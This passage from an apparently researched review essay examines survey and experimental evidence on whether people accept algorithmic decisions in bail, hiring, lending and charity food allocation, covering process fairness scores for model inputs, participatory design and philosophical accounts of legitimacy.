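| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

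Having a human decide was therefore worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. The researchers also tested whether people want an appeal only to get mistakes corrected, in which case it should be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. Its value changed by less than three percentage points between error rates of 10% and 30%. This suggests that people partly want an appeal for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them with respect. However, respondents never learned how often appeals succeeded, and some may have assumed that a bad system would also have bad reviewers.

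Similarly, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, even if the adjustments allowed were too small to improve them much.

### Inputs and governance in the same study

The studies above measure other influences on acceptance but not inputs. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, included both. In nine surveys, Mechanical Turk workers each read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as whether to hire someone, pay an insurance claim or suggest a song. They used a slider, scored from -100 to 100, to rate how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

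The descriptions varied at random. In some, the decision was partly based on the person's race and ethnicity or on the day of the week, and in others on their online activity, searches and purchases. The outcome was either good or bad for the person. The company either only notified people that a computer had made the decision or also took a further step, such as offering an appeal. The table shows the results from the survey of 470 respondents that varied all of these.

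| Change in the description | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity instead of online activity | -39.6 |
| Day of the week instead of online activity | -22.9 |
| Hiring or insurance instead of a less important decision | -19.1 |
| Bad outcome instead of good | -16.7 |
| Yearly outside audit instead of notice | +2.2 |
| Appeal instead of notice | +1.7 |
| Professional overseer instead of notice | +0.3 |
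| Impact assessment instead of notice | -2.0 |

Using race reduced a decision's perceived legitimacy more than twice as much as a bad outcome did, and none of the four safeguards differed significantly from simple notice. People rated the legitimacy of decisions that did not use race at 33 on average when the outcome was good and -4 when it was bad. When the decision used race, even a good outcome rated -34, lower than a bad outcome when race was not used.

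An appeal helped much less when the company had used dubious inputs. In the survey that didn't mention race or the day of the week, offering an appeal instead of notice raised ratings by 8.3 points, and an appeal closed much of the gap in ratings between bad outcomes and good ones. In the survey that did mention them, the gain was 1.7 points, which was not significant. This makes sense if people value an appeal as a way to put things right. An applicant can contest a wrong fact about themselves, but an appeal board that follows the same rules will still count their race.

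One of the surveys described humans instead of a computer program. People penalised a human for using race by 40.3 points and a program by 42.4. The average rating was -17.1 for the human and -20.7 for the program, a difference of less than a tenth of the penalty for race. Different workers took the two surveys, so the exact gap means little, but the results don't seem to show any great dislike of computers as such.

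However, race and the day of the week are extreme choices of input, since race is the standard example of discrimination and the day of the week is absurd. The descriptions also introduced the input with "It turns out", as if exposing a secret, and didn't say whether it improved accuracy. The outcome happened to an imaginary person, and it might have mattered much more to respondents if they had lost a job themselves.

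*Governing algorithmic decisions*, a companion study by Waldman and Martin, used a less shocking contrast between inputs and found a very different ranking. It covered public decisions ranging from which potholes to fix to whom to release on parole. The decisions used either data the agency had gathered for that purpose or data from people's online browsing. The descriptions also varied in how often the decisions were wrong, from 10% to 50% of the time, and in whether the agency gave notice, hired a professional to oversee the program, or did neither.

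Using browsing data lowered legitimacy by 8.3 points among the 294 people who rated algorithms. Each ten-percentage-point increase in mistakes lowered it by 10.8 points, and oversight raised it by 34 points compared with doing nothing. According to the paper's introduction, the source of the data made no difference, but the paper's regression shows that the small penalty for browsing data was statistically significant. The penalty was much larger, 22.8 points, among the 305 people who rated the same decisions made by humans. Perhaps people doubt that an official can make sense of someone's browsing history, or find it creepier for a person to read it.

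People also penalised humans more than algorithms for mistakes, by 14.8 points for each extra ten percentage points of error, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would suggest. But reading that a program is wrong 20% of the time is different from watching it make a bad forecast, which is what put off Dietvorst's participants.

The two studies also found different effects of human oversight. For public agencies, a professional overseer raised legitimacy by 11 points more than notice did. For companies, an overseer made no significant difference in most of the surveys and was 6.5 points worse than notice in one. The results may differ because the public-sector descriptions mentioned mistakes, which gave the overseer an obvious purpose, or because people expect more from a government.

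### Why do the rankings differ?

The most important reason is that the results of any conjoint survey, including these, depend on the range of options. The gap between race and online activity is wide, while the gap between browsing data and purpose-built data is narrower. The range also matters for accuracy. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% was worth 28.5 points to job seekers, but if each percentage point counts equally, a cut from 15% to 10% would be worth about 7 points, roughly as much as a bias audit.

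Preferences can also reverse depending on whether people see the options together or separately, as the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996. Shown two second-hand music dictionaries together, people would pay more for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition. People who saw only one of them would pay more for the undamaged one, because they had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot. An error rate of 20% is similarly hard to judge without another system for comparison, but anyone can have an opinion on a decision that uses race. So showing systems side by side should make accuracy count for more, as it did when people chose between algorithms in the 2024 hiring experiment.

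Judging inputs side by side can also exaggerate differences between them. Kiviat's respondents rated a whole list of inputs and put accident history 2.4 points above grocery purchases. In the hiring experiment by Morse and colleagues, each person saw one notice, and the promise to ignore race and gender added only 0.22 points on a scale of the same length. The two studies tested different inputs, and some readers of the ordinary notice may have assumed that the company ignored race anyway. But part of the gap probably arises because people tend to rank items when they see them in a list, whereas applicants normally see one notice.

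The wording of the question seems to matter less than the service being allocated. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) gave 747 Mechanical Turk workers randomly varied facts about two people and asked which of them should receive a service, or lose it. Each worker made ten such choices, then said how important each fact had been, and these answers broadly matched the choices. Mentioning fairness or asking about taking a service away made a difference only when the stakes were low. People took someone's upbringing into account for affordable housing but not for a COVID medication. Nearly everyone ignored race when it was listed, although racial bias still affected the choices indirectly, through criminal justice.

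Hannan and colleagues prefer forced choices partly because a 2015 test by Jens Hainmueller and colleagues found that conjoint answers came within about two percentage points of real behaviour. That test compared the answers with Swiss votes on which immigrants should get citizenship, so it supports using the method to study how people judge others. It gives less reason to think that a job seeker who imagines a rejection will react like one who has just been rejected. The qualification experiment is better evidence on that point because the workers believed their result was real.

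There is still no good direct estimate of how people weigh inputs against other factors. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found only six studies of how fair people thought particular inputs were. Of the later conjoint studies, the one on hiring left out the inputs, and Hannan and colleagues varied facts about people but not accuracy or oversight. A better study would show job seekers a few disputed but realistic inputs, such as employment gaps or credit history, and vary them independently of the error rate and of who makes the final decision.

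### What people make of differences between groups

Besides its inputs, an algorithm's effect on groups influences whether people accept it, and their reactions depend on the kind of inequality. In the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, people preferred a model that made black and white defendants equally likely to be wrongly marked as dangerous over one that was equally accurate for both. The first kind of equality matters more to a defendant, because accuracy also counts errors in their favour, which do them no harm.

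People may also dislike unequal treatment even when it is meant to help. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared algorithms that treat groups alike with affirmative ones, which favour disadvantaged groups, and discriminatory ones. On average, participants rated the affirmative algorithm 2.0 points less fair than the one that treated groups alike, and the discriminatory algorithm 2.2 points less fair. The difference between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms was not statistically significant. These averages can hide strong support for affirmative algorithms and strong opposition to them, but they give reason to doubt that equalising measures will win general approval.

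The cancer survey by Tong and colleagues also varied whether the researchers said they had the same amount of training data for each race, or 3 or 20 times as much for one. A gap caused by a shortage of data is a flaw that a hospital could fix by collecting more, but a gap may be unavoidable if a cancer is harder to detect in one group. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw it this way. Its abstract says they were especially willing to keep gaps that fitted the imbalance in the data, while its introduction says they found gaps less acceptable if they blamed the data. The survey is too small to settle the question.

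## How are people's judgments of inputs built into a model, and what does it cost?

Most of the surveys so far only record what people think. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) also used the answers to choose a model's inputs. They looked for the most accurate model whose inputs met a required level of public approval.

### Scoring a set of inputs

The researchers asked workers three questions about each input: whether it is fair to use, whether it is fair if it makes the prediction more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes the model overestimate the risk of one group, such as African Americans, more often than another's. Workers were mostly more likely to approve of an input if it improved accuracy, as an earlier section described, and less likely if it created a disparity. In the 2016 version of the survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that mentioning a racial disparity cut approval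 from 95% to 83% for prior offences, from 74% to 61% for juvenile felonies and from 44% to 32% for age. Approval of using race fell only from 21% to 17%.

The process fairness score combines these answers. It is the share of people surveyed who find every input in a model's set fair to use:

score = (people who accept every input in the set) ÷ (people surveyed)

Suppose that, of ten people, nine accept prior offences as an input, five accept age, and four accept both. A model that uses only prior offences scores 0.9, one that uses only age scores 0.5, and one that uses both scores 0.4.

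The score has three versions, one for each question. The accuracy version uses people's answers to the accuracy question for inputs that improve accuracy in the data, and their answers to the plain question for all other inputs. The disparity version works the same way. The researchers use the data to determine how each input affects accuracy and disparity because they think people are good at judging whether an input is relevant or private but bad at predicting its effect on the results.

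Their test of whether an input improves accuracy is easy to pass. A model using only that input must beat a model with no inputs by at least 5% of the accuracy gap between using no inputs and using all of them. On the Broward County data, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points. An input can pass even if it adds no accuracy to a model that already uses prior offences.

Models with many inputs tend to get low scores. Suppose a model uses ten inputs and 90% of people accept each one. If approvals are independent, meaning that a person's view of one input doesn't help predict their view of another, the score is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The model with age in the first example scored higher, at 0.4, even though half the people in that example rejected age.

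People's approvals of different inputs aren't independent. If 10% of people object to each of ten inputs, the score is 0.9 when the same people object every time and zero when a different 10% object to each. In the 2016 survey, the most accurate model used age, sex, race, prior offences, juvenile misdemeanours and other juvenile offences. Multiplying their approval rates, which assumes independence, gives about 0.01, but the model's actual score was 0.12. People who accept the unpopular inputs evidently tend to accept the others as well.

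### Searching for the best model

Adding an input can lower the score but never raise it. Anyone who already objects to something in the set will still object, and someone who accepted everything so far may object to the new input.

The damage an input does also shrinks as the set grows, because each person can drop out only once. Suppose that eight of the ten people reject race. A model that uses only race scores 0.2, so adding race to an empty set costs 0.8. If the set already contains prior offences and age, only four people are left to lose, so adding race costs at most 0.4. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If u is the unfairness of a set (1 minus its score), A is a set of inputs, B is a larger set that contains A, and f is an input outside both, then:

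u(A with f) − u(A) ≥ u(B with f) − u(B)

This property makes a fast search possible. A computer can easily train a model on each of the 512 possible sets of nine inputs, but 30 inputs have over a billion possible sets. The researchers used an algorithm that Rishabh Iyer and Jeff Bilmes published in 2013. Roughly, it estimates how much approval each input would lose, picks the inputs that add the most accuracy relative to that loss until it reaches the limit, then updates the estimates and repeats. The estimates are a useful guide because adding an input to a set never loses more approval than adding it to a smaller set within that one. If an input could be harmless alone but greatly reduce approval when combined with others, a designer might have to try every combination to find out.

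Accuracy also tends to show diminishing returns, with a new input usually helping less when the model already has several others. This pattern doesn't hold exactly, so the algorithm's mathematical guarantees don't strictly apply. The researchers therefore compared the sets it chose with the true best sets at 21 different limits and found them very close. Quinzan, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Feature Selection with Fairness Constraints*, have since proposed a faster search that doesn't need diminishing returns.

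### What the limit costs in accuracy

The researchers tested the method on ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained their own simple models instead of using Northpointe's software. The table shows the 2016 results for three of the 512 models, with all three versions of the score.

| Model | Accuracy | Score, plain question | Score, accuracy version | Score, disparity version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
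| No inputs (always predicts the commoner outcome) | 55.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Most accurate | 68.1% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The best model without age, sex or race was right 64.5% of the time. Leaving out those three inputs led to about 36 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants than using all the inputs, and using only prior offences led to about 50 more. Whether this loss of accuracy is large depends on the comparison. Using all the inputs improved on guessing by only 12.5 percentage points, and prior offences alone provided 7.5 of them.

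In the 2018 study, accuracy rose unevenly as the researchers relaxed the limit. It rose steeply when the limit first allowed prior offences, then slowly as the search added details of the charge and juvenile felonies. When the limit allowed 55% of people to object, the search kept prior offences but replaced the added inputs with age, and accuracy jumped again. After that it barely improved.

For this dataset, choosing a minimum score is mostly a choice about whether to use age. A model that includes age can't score higher than the share of people who accept its use, which was 44% in 2016. A minimum of 0.5 rules age out and a minimum of 0.4 might allow it, but the method provides no basis for choosing between them. The Michigan bail scale lost much less accuracy when its maker removed age, though its accuracy was measured differently. The loss may have been smaller because the scale still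 had eight inputs.

The second test was to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, using data on New York police stops from 2011. Workers tended to accept inputs closely tied to the stop, such as suspicion of a violent crime. They were less accepting of vaguer ones, such as "acting furtively", and least accepting of personal traits such as sex and race. The trade-off between approval and accuracy was even clearer than in Broward County.

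However, these accuracy figures don't describe real stops. In the original records, 97% of cases had the same outcome, so a model could be right 97% of the time by always predicting it. The researchers balanced the two outcomes to make the test meaningful, so guessing would be right half the time.

### Does a popular set of inputs also give fairer outcomes?

On both datasets, models with high process fairness scores also had high outcome fairness. The researchers measured outcome unfairness by comparing how often the model wrongly predicted the bad outcome for white and non-white people, doing the same for the good outcome, and adding the two gaps, for a total between 0 and 2. For comparison, ProPublica's figures for black and white defendants give a total of 0.42 for the real COMPAS scores (0.22 plus 0.20).

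Some models with low process fairness scores had very uneven errors, but unpopular inputs did not always lead to uneven errors. The most accurate Broward model in 2016 scored only 0.12 for process fairness, and its two error gaps added up to about 0.23.

The researchers attribute the result to the popular inputs in these datasets having very little correlation with race. They don't expect it to hold in general, because popular inputs that are correlated with race can still produce unequal outcomes. There is also little evidence from Broward County about sets of inputs with high approval scores. Going by the 2016 approval rates, the only set that could score above 0.86 on the plain question is prior offences alone.

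A later test on the same data looks less encouraging. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained a model on only the three inputs least correlated with race. They had to relax their usual cut-off for a weak correlation from 0.10 to 0.20 because every input in this dataset was so closely related to race. The share of people predicted to reoffend still differed by 18 percentage points between African Americans and everyone else.

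The two results are closer than they seem. The two error gaps in Wang's model averaged 0.149, so they add up to about 0.30. That looks good on a scale that runs to 2, on which some of the 2016 models scored above 1. But Wang and colleagues call any average gap above 0.10 unfair, so the model is unfair by their standard. The comparison is only approximate because the studies also grouped defendants differently.

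### Choices hidden in the score

A score between 0 and 1 depends on who answers the survey, though it can look objective. The 100 workers surveyed in 2016 included 84 white people and only three black people, while 51% of the defendants in the data were black. The researchers acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may not be the right people to ask. Small differences between groups can matter if a designer uses a cut-off. When the question mentioned racial disparity, 61% of men but only 44% of women accepted juvenile misdemeanours as an input, so a rule requiring majority approval would admit it if only men voted and exclude it if only women did. The survey had only 54 men and 46 women, so the gap could be due to chance.

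The political gap that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found is better established. Because of this gap, a fixed minimum score for inputs would produce different models depending on the political mix of the people surveyed, while a rule that drops the three least popular inputs would be much less sensitive to that mix. *Algorithmic Fairness: Not a Purely Technical but Socio-Technical Property* (2025) adds that respondents may be prejudiced and that their judgments may change as they learn more, so a score could go out of date.

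The choice of question also affects a model's score. The most accurate Broward model scored 0.12 on the plain question and 0.34 on the accuracy version.

Another choice is to count only people who accept every input, so anyone who objects to one input counts as rejecting the whole model. Averaging the approval rates instead would raise the score for prior offences and age from 0.4 to 0.7 in the example with ten people. But averaging would let a designer make up for including race by adding several popular inputs, even useless ones. The strict rule prevents this, but it lowers the scores of long lists of mostly uncontroversial inputs.

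A little evidence suggests that people are less strict in practice. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) had 18 people without AI training write their own fairness tests for a credit-rating model. Thirteen set rules for combining their tests, and only two of the thirteen required the model to pass every test. The tests covered outcomes as well as inputs, so this isn't direct evidence about lists of inputs.

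The surveys also cover one input at a time, on the assumption that someone who accepts each input accepts them all together. That assumption makes the fast search possible, but it could be wrong. People might accept questions about someone's job, address and debts separately but feel that together they amount to a judgment of social class. They might also accept an input only in combination with another. In the experiment by Nyarko and colleagues, many people came to accept the use of race after reading that it changes what an arrest record means, which is a reason to use race alongside arrests and not by itself.

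Finally, people can't say how much an input should count by answering yes or no. Luo's participants could set the weights themselves. Twelve of them wrote rules about inputs, and nine of those wanted to exclude some inputs completely. Eight wrote more detailed rules. For example, one wanted credit history to count most, savings to count too, and sex and age to have no weight even if they were in the data. Another wanted savings to count for more than credit history. People who agree that credit history is a fair input can therefore still want different models.

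People also disagree about which inputs to check for unfairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), another study of credit ratings, the inputs experts usually check were age, sex and foreign worker status. Five of the 26 participants left out sex and foreign worker status, and four left out age.

### Choosing inputs without a survey

Later methods mostly avoid asking people to judge inputs. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) adds inputs to a model based on accuracy minus a weight times unfairness. If an input raises accuracy by 0.03 and unfairness by 0.02, a weight of 1 gives a net gain of 0.01 and the input is added, but a weight of 2 gives a net loss of 0.01 and it is left out.

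Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets. Higher weights reduced unfairness in most cases, and accuracy usually fell roughly in proportion. Where there was little unfairness to begin with, changing the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy.

But the method measures unfairness as a statistical gap in a model's results, using any of six measures, rather than as public disapproval. It could drop prior offences, which nearly everyone accepts, and keep grocery receipts, which most people reject. The designer also has to choose the weight and the measure, instead of the minimum score and the survey question.

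Different automatic methods of choosing inputs can produce very different models. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) compares its own method, which picks inputs by cause and effect, with two others. On COMPAS data, its method was right 57.2% of the time, little better than guessing, while the other two were right 63.0% and 67.9% of the time. The 67.9% method had a gap of 24 percentage points between groups in its predictions, compared with 10 for the 63.0% method.

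Wang and colleagues object to scoring a model by its list of inputs, because a model can have access to race and hardly use it. They propose examining how the model uses its inputs instead. They match each person with the most similar person in the other group, for example a man with a woman whose records are nearly the same. They then use a standard technique to split each prediction into the contributions of its inputs, and test whether these contributions differ between the two groups. The test result is close to 1 if the contributions are alike and close to 0 if they clearly differ.

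*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built this idea into training by penalising the model whenever it treated the members of a matched pair differently. Across seven datasets, the average result rose from 0.16 to 0.92, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.5%. On the COMPAS data, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.3%, but the gap between racial groups in predicted reoffending grew from 24 to 26 percentage points.

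This method loses far less accuracy than dropping age, sex and race, but it checks only for different treatment of the groups that the designer has named. A model that counted a father's arrest against black and white defendants in the same way could get a perfect result, although most people in the bail surveys thought it unfair to use a family's criminal history. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if the model treated both groups alike, so 0.92 doesn't mean that a model is 92% fair. It also depends on how many pairs the researchers compare, which was 100 here.

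## Does agreement on the inputs make a decision legitimate?

A court could choose a bail model by the method in the last section, then tell a defendant it has jailed that most people surveyed approved of every input. The defendant might reasonably ask why that should matter to them. The court would have to reply that the public agreed on what counts, so it has the right to act on the result. This is a claim about normative legitimacy, and a survey can support it only with the help of an argument. The argument needs four premises:

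1. The people affected can find out which inputs the algorithm uses.
2. They agree that those inputs are fair to use.
3. The decision depends only on those inputs.
4. If people have agreed on what counts, those who lose have a reason to accept the result.

The third premise fails if a model can recover an excluded input from the permitted ones, a possibility the next section examines. The other three premises are doubtful even when the third holds.

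### Why should people who lose accept the result?

The fourth premise is most plausible for something like a lottery. If a school has too few places and the families agree to draw lots, a family that loses has no complaint, because nothing apart from the draw determines who should have won. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called this pure procedural justice. He contrasted it with a criminal trial, where the right verdict depends on whether the defendant is guilty, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong one.

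A bail decision, like a trial verdict, can be wrong even if everyone agrees on the inputs. If a judge jails a defendant who would have returned to court, the judge has made a mistake, and agreement on the inputs could show at most that the judge was entitled to risk it. Agreement can do more to make a decision legitimate when there is no right answer, as when a charity decides which of two food pantries should get a van full of bread.

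It also matters who agreed. One patient's consent to an operation doesn't allow the surgeon to operate on the next patient, and Mechanical Turk workers' approval of a list of inputs doesn't mean that a defendant in Florida has consented to their use. Most defendants couldn't refuse anyway, whereas a borrower who dislikes one lender's inputs can at least try another. So if agreement makes a decision legitimate, individual consent probably isn't the reason. Political philosophy offers two other explanations. A community can authorise someone to decide, or the decision-maker can rely on reasons that everyone could accept.

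### Authorisation by a community

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't shape yours. Lazar argues that even well-used power is in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and people's collective control of their shared lives. Anyone who governs others therefore has to justify what they use power for, how they use it, and why they should be the one to use it.

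The "how" test requires the powerful to stay within limits, follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who challenge them. The "who" test requires them to have a right to decide in the first place. Lazar thinks this right comes from democratic authorisation when the power governs people. COMPAS shows why the "who" test matters. Before such software existed, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. Now the head of Northpointe could do so by telling the company's engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

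Agreement on the inputs helps mainly with the "how" test. If nearly everyone thinks a father's arrest has nothing to do with his son's bail, a court that counts it against the son will struggle to argue that it treats like cases alike. But survey agreement doesn't help much with the "who" test, because respondents have no power to authorise anyone. New York's ban on using age, sex or marital status in pretrial tools has a much better claim to democratic authority than an identical list from an online survey would.

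Some philosophers hold that anyone who uses power competently has the right to use it. On their view, an accurate and well-run bail tool needs nobody's agreement, and public approval of its inputs matters only if it helps the tool work. Lazar replies that people who govern well without permission still deny others an equal say. Whether public approval of the inputs matters in itself therefore depends partly on whether governing people well without asking them can wrong them.

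### Can people know what they are agreeing to?

Authorisation, like consent, is doubtful when people don't know what they are authorising. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of the names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. The town may have chosen this person, but you have no way to tell, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give the constables authority has failed. People who authorise power must be able to check that others are using it properly, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement.

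Algorithms often don't meet this requirement. Companies keep them secret, they can have too many parts for anyone to understand the whole, and machine learning can produce patterns that even experts can't interpret. People may also be wrong about the inputs. For example, some of the ten inputs in the best-known bail survey probably don't affect the COMPAS risk scores, so even unanimous approval of all ten would have been approval of a program somewhat different from the real one.

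Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to work out whether the system as a whole operates properly, even if not everyone can understand every decision, and that its operators should be able to explain it if asked. They owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person judged. If a court jails the right defendant by a method that nobody authorised, the defendant may have little to complain about, but everyone else has lost some control over who governs them. So the defendant's agreement to the inputs isn't enough to make the decision legitimate.

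*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes Lazar's view that operators must reveal the decision rules and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. A list of inputs would be only a small part of that explanation. For example, a court in another state can't learn from the published inputs of the Michigan bail scale whether defendants from one Michigan county are a good guide to its own defendants.

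### Reasons that everyone could accept

Even fully informed people disagree about many inputs, as the bail and insurance surveys found. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and explains that its statistics support the inputs it used, but the applicant distrusts the statistics or thinks it is wrong to use those inputs however well they predict. If the bank's standards always decide the matter, its explanation is a formality, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual beliefs can block a careful and accurate system.

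Rawls and others developed one answer, public reason, which requires people who impose rules on each other to justify them by principles that every reasonable person could accept, rather than by one group's religion or philosophy. For the bank, this covers moral choices, such as ignoring an applicant's religion, and factual claims, such as that a correlation is real. It also rules out some complaints. For example, a tenant who used to find flats easily because landlords favoured his religion has no good objection when a new scoring system ignores religion.

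The idea may even limit which statistics count as a reason. Women may have fewer car accidents on average, but being a woman doesn't cause anyone to drive carefully. Some people think an insurer needs a causal link before it can charge men more. Kiviat's respondents might well agree, since they wanted a connection that made sense to them.

Public reason depends on what people could reasonably accept, whereas a poll measures what they do accept. A prejudiced majority's approval would not justify using an input, and one person's good objection could be enough to exclude it. Supporters of public reason admit that it is hard to decide which objections are reasonable. Hundreds of Germans wrote that nobody should be judged by comparison with others. If that objection is reasonable, almost every risk score is illegitimate. If it isn't, somebody has to explain why in terms those people could accept.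 Public reason is probably more useful for ruling out religion or race as inputs than for settling whether a court may consider an unstable job.

### Building an algorithm with the people it affects

A more practical approach is to have the people concerned build the algorithm together. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor areas could mean longer drives.

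Lee and colleagues think that a policy is legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it, and that helping to design it can give them one. Over a year, they worked with 23 participants: the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for the recipient organisations. The algorithm's eight inputs described organisations rather than individuals, and included travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers took these inputs from an earlier study of what the people involved thought was fair.

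Each participant then built a model of their own judgment. They compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. A program found the weights on the inputs that best fitted their choices. In a later session, participants could write a scoring rule by hand instead. Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten thought the fitted model represented them better and five preferred their own rule.

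When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B ranks first. The system shows the top twelve organisations to a member of staff, who makes the final choice.

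Some groups' votes counted for more than others'. All but one of the participants who considered the matter thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The index was 68 for the staff's real choices, 42 for the algorithm, and 32 for choosing recipients at random. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, yet the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Participants said that including different groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in the charity.

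The test used old records, and the charity had not yet started using the algorithm. The study had no comparison group, and participants gave their opinions to researchers they had come to know over several sessions. Still, this is good evidence that ordinary people can agree on a working algorithm, at least when it has only eight inputs. It is weaker evidence about bail or lending, because the food charity's choices had no right answer and its participants shared a goal. Lee and colleagues say they don't know what would happen if opinions were polarised.

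### Who took part, and who didn't

The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but they did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. The three participants from the charity's staff had almost half of the votes between them. The participants chose how to divide the votes, but a different group might have chosen another split.

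Any measure that counts approval has the same problem. Suppose 100 people judge whether a lender should consider changes of address. Ninety have lived in one place for years, and they all approve. The other ten have moved often, perhaps because they grew up in foster care or served in the army, and they all object. Approval is 90%, higher than for most inputs in the bail surveys, yet everyone the input would hurt objects to it. The process fairness score doesn't reflect this because it counts all objections equally.

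Giving those ten people a veto isn't a general solution, because the same rule would let people with long criminal records veto the use of criminal records. Somebody has to judge whether an objection is justified, and that can't be decided by counting votes. Estornell and colleagues make a similar point about their own hiring experiment, warning that "what is popular need not be the same as what is right".

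Whom an organisation asks also matters, since the people who chose the algorithm in that experiment cared more about accuracy than the workers did. Rawls suggested choosing rules as if you didn't know your own place in society, and an agreement reached that way would carry more weight with the people who lose out. But people usually know whether they have good eyesight or a criminal record before anyone asks them about the inputs.

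The opposite risk is that participants agree on something unacceptable. Lee and colleagues suggest using public reason to limit what people can vote for. They had already limited the choice themselves by leaving out each organisation's type and address, because these might reveal the race, sex or age of its clients and prompt biased answers. This may have been wise, but the community did not make the decision.

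### Agreeing on a list is not agreeing on a rule

The food charity's participants agreed much more about which inputs to use than about how to use them. Staff gave far more weight to travel time and the time since the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups gave most inputs roughly equal weight. Some people favoured larger organisations and others smaller ones, so they could have approved the same list of inputs and then used size in opposite directions.

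One member of staff wrote a rule by hand that favoured organisations in poor areas, but the model fitted to her choices between pairs of organisations put more weight on travel time. She eventually chose the fitted model, saying that the practical considerations mattered most. Other participants found comparing pairs emotional, because it made them think of real organisations, whereas writing rules felt more detached. So even one person's agreement on the weights can depend on how they are asked.

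Seeing how other people weighted the inputs can also reduce trust. One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped build it. But she trusted the charity less after learning that its staff put little weight on poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

People who accept the same inputs for a bail tool may disagree about whether it should predict a missed hearing or a new arrest. They may also disagree about how much risk justifies jail, and so about where to set the cutoffs. A defendant could therefore accept every input and still have a good objection to the decision.

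### Consultation for show

Organisations can also ask for people's opinions without intending to act on them. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, described a ladder of participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guarantees that people's views will affect the result.

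Most surveys of inputs would count as consultation on this ladder. Respondents don't choose the inputs on the list, can't reject the whole system, and usually don't hear what happened next. The organisation also chooses the question, and the choice can greatly change a model's score. A company that wanted a certificate of approval could try several questions and publish the most favourable result.

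Lee and colleagues distinguish between direct participation, where people's models go into the final algorithm, and indirect participation, where designers hear people's views and keep full control. Indirect participation can still correct an organisation's mistakes. The charity's staff, for example, had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but found that some gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. However, outsiders can hardly tell honest consultation from consultation for show unless the organisation reports what it changed. According to Lee and colleagues, research on participation suggests that organisations are especially likely to skip this step.

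### Having a say, a fair process and good results

Political scientists divide legitimacy into three kinds. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, for example through elections; the term doesn't refer to the data an algorithm uses. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair and open process, and output legitimacy comes from good results. Whether an algorithm should use someone's address is mostly a question about throughput legitimacy, but letting the public decide is a way to add input legitimacy.

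Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) measured all three in *With AI through the energy crisis*, building on an earlier experiment that two of them had run. In that experiment, in April 2019, 572 members of a German survey panel read about how the European Union might divide its annual budget, with politicians deciding alone, an algorithm deciding alone, or politicians deciding after an algorithm made suggestions. The questions on input legitimacy included whether "people like me" could influence the decision.

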